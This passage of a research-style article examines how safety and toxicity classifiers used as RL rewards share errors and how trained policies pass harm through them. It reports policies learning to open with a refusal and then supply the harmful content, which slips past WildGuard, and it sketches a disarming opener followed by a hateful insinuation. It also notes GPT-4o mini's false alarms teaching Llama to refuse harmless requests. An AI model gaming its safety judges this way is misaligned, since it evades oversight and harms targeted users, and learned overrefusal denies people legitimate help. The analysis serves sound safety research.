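On the labelled test, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, had 29 confident misses when the team allowed it to be unsure as often as Jev. If the two judges' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about 3 of the 30 responses that Jev missed. It missed 15 of them, and WildGuard missed 16.

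If each of the 267 harmful responses is counted as either a confident miss or not, the errors of Jev and Llama Guard 3 have a correlation of about 0.45, so the two judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones. If a developer used the stricter of the two scores as the reward, 15 of the 267 responses would still earn a high reward. That is half the number Jev confidently misses on its own, but if the two judges' errors were independent, using the stricter score would have cut that number by nine-tenths.

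A new version of Jev still had 29 confident misses. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the original version's misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but it left 63% of all responses without a confident verdict, and a second judge would have had to evaluate those.

### The amount and the share of passed harm

The team next trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with 256 responses per step. Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also scored the responses, but their scores did not affect the reward. The team used their scores to calculate two percentages. The amount of passed harm is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that are both harmful and confidently passed by the reward judge. The share is the percentage of harmful responses that the reward judge confidently passes.

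The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for Llama, using Qwen3Guard to classify what is harmful. Each reward had two runs.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Amount passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Jev, probability | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| Jev, yes or no | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
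| Jev, yes or no | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |
| WildGuard, probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 3% → 55% |
| WildGuard, probability | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 2% → 33% |

When Jev's probability was the reward, training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it couldn't, so Jev passed a larger share of the harm that remained. The amount it passed still fell in all 11 runs with this kind of reward, significantly in seven of them. A developer who looked only at the share might think that the policy was learning to exploit Jev.

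The yes-or-no reward came from the same judge, but the amount of passed harm rose significantly in both runs. The usual benchmark, HarmBench, would not have revealed this, because compliance with its harmful requests fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so the policy appeared safer.

The uneven training signal described earlier is a likely reason for the rise, though the team didn't establish that it was the cause. In the few groups of replies that earned differing yes-or-no rewards, the rewards varied about seven times as much as with probabilities. The team tested the yes-or-no reward only on Llama, and the increase was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts. When measured with gpt-oss, the change on those prompts was not significant.

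### When the reference judges disagree

When WildGuard was the reward, the result depended on the reference judge. The amount of harmful text that WildGuard passed hardly changed when Qwen3Guard was the judge. When gpt-oss was the judge, the amount rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other.

Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses from late in training as unsafe. WildGuard evidently gave many of them a high reward. Lee and colleagues would have missed the problem if Qwen3Guard had been their only reference judge, so they recommend using two.

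The same could happen with hate speech. A policy might learn to open with "I would never judge anyone by where they come from" and then add the comment about the spoons. If the reward and the reference classifier both give too much weight to the opening, neither will reveal the problem.

### What a second judge adds

In some runs, the team sent every response that Jev was unsure about to GPT-4o mini, an older general model from OpenAI. GPT-4o mini flagged seven of the nine responses in this uncertain range that people later labelled harmful, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. Those false alarms taught Llama to refuse. The table gives results for two runs of each kind, with refusals measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

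| | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Jev only | 4.0% and 15.3% | 25.6% and 15.7% |
| Jev and GPT-4o mini | 2.3% and 9.7% | 49.7% and 39.3% |

The reduction in harmful answers was too small to distinguish from chance, but refusals rose by more than chance would explain. A stronger second judge would probably increase refusals less. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same uncertain responses, it flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones and eight of the nine harmful ones.

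A second judge can't correct Jev's confident misses because it never receives them, and it might not catch them if it did. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict as Jev on about 98% of the responses that Jev was confident about. People labelled as harmful ten responses that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-4o mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both recent and much more capable models, caught the same one and missed the other nine. Ten responses are too few for a precise rate, but greater capability evidently didn't remove the shared errors.

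### What people made of the missed harm

Those human labels come from the last step of the procedure, in which two annotators read 200 responses from the final 50 training steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial.

Only 13.3% of the 60 were harmful according to the final label, which usually followed one designated annotator. At least one annotator called 33.3% of them harmful, but the two never both called a confidently passed response harmful. Their agreement over the whole sample was low (κ = 0.21). By the final labels, the reference judges' count of confident misses was seven to nine times too high.

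This weakens the results from training, because much of the "passed harm" may not be harm. It probably weakens the figure of 15 shared misses too, although those labels came from a different dataset. If a human label is wrong, every judge that correctly disagrees with it appears to make the same error. Afrin and Shihab's result about noisy checks applies to this case. Some of the 15 are probably real harm that both judges missed, and others may be disputes about the label, but nobody has worked out the proportions.

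Repeating this test for implicit hate will raise the same difficulty. Raters usually agree less about implicit hate than about open hate, so a panel of classifiers could appear to make more errors, and to share more of them, than it does.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared training data is one established cause of shared errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that, on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same individuals. Those datasets are not about toxicity, but the effect should carry over to toxicity classifiers, because models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcuts.

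Toxicity classifiers share a lot of training data. Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and so were many of the research models that copy its approach. Civil Comments appears in the training sets of reward models, steering methods and evaluators. A developer who combines three such classifiers may get little more than the judgments of one group of crowd workers.

Even very different classifiers can make the same error if they are trained on the same labels. Suppose a fifth of all possible raters recognise an allusion, and a dataset stores the majority vote of five raters. A classifier trained on that dataset learns to score such texts at about 0.06, as in the earlier calculation. An encoder and a guard model would both approach this score as they fit the labels better, so their errors would become more alike.

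The HateXplain experiments by Muhumuza and colleagues fit this account. They tried three ways of using the crowd workers' votes, and none made the classifier accurate on disputed posts. Averaging the three classifiers would probably not have helped either, because all three learned from the same disputed votes.

An audit of five commercial services by Hartmann and colleagues provides some direct evidence of shared false alarms. They found that the names of groups contributed to false alarms across the services. They also examined harmless sentences containing words such as "queer" and "trans", many of them reclaimed terms or counter-speech. All the services except Perspective flagged these sentences, so a majority vote of the five would have flagged them too.

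The evidence that classifiers miss the same implicit hate is less direct. In the same audit, all five services often missed implicit hate, but not necessarily in the same texts. Their miss rates on ToxiGen ranged from 36% to 75%. All five would miss about 5% of the hateful statements if their errors were independent, and 36% if the errors overlapped as much as possible. A developer can measure the overlap for a particular set of classifiers by running them all on the same few hundred labelled texts and counting the hateful ones that every classifier misses.

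The most likely explanation for shared misses is that the classifiers were trained on data that contained few insinuations and was labelled by raters who often didn't recognise them. There is evidence for both parts of this explanation, but no experiment has traced joint misses on implicit hate to particular data or labels. If the explanation is right, adding one classifier trained on new examples labelled by members of the targeted groups would improve a reward more than adding several trained on old forum comments.

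### No direct test on implicit hate

A search of research preprints found no study in which a language model was trained against several combined toxicity classifiers and people then rated its output for implicit hate. One may exist elsewhere, but the available evidence on shared errors comes from related problems: sentence comparison, summaries, harmful instructions and the labelling of existing comments.

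*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), a more typical detoxification study, uses 1 minus the Perspective score as its reward and also measures the result with Perspective. The reward and the measurement therefore share every error, so a shift from open abuse to insinuation could count as a success.

The missing study would be expensive because implicit hate is rare in most models' output. If 2% of replies were implicitly hateful after training with one classifier and 1% after training with several, people would have to rate about 2,300 replies from each model to give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 per model. Prompts that tend to provoke implicit hate would reduce the number needed, but the result would then apply only to prompts of that kind.
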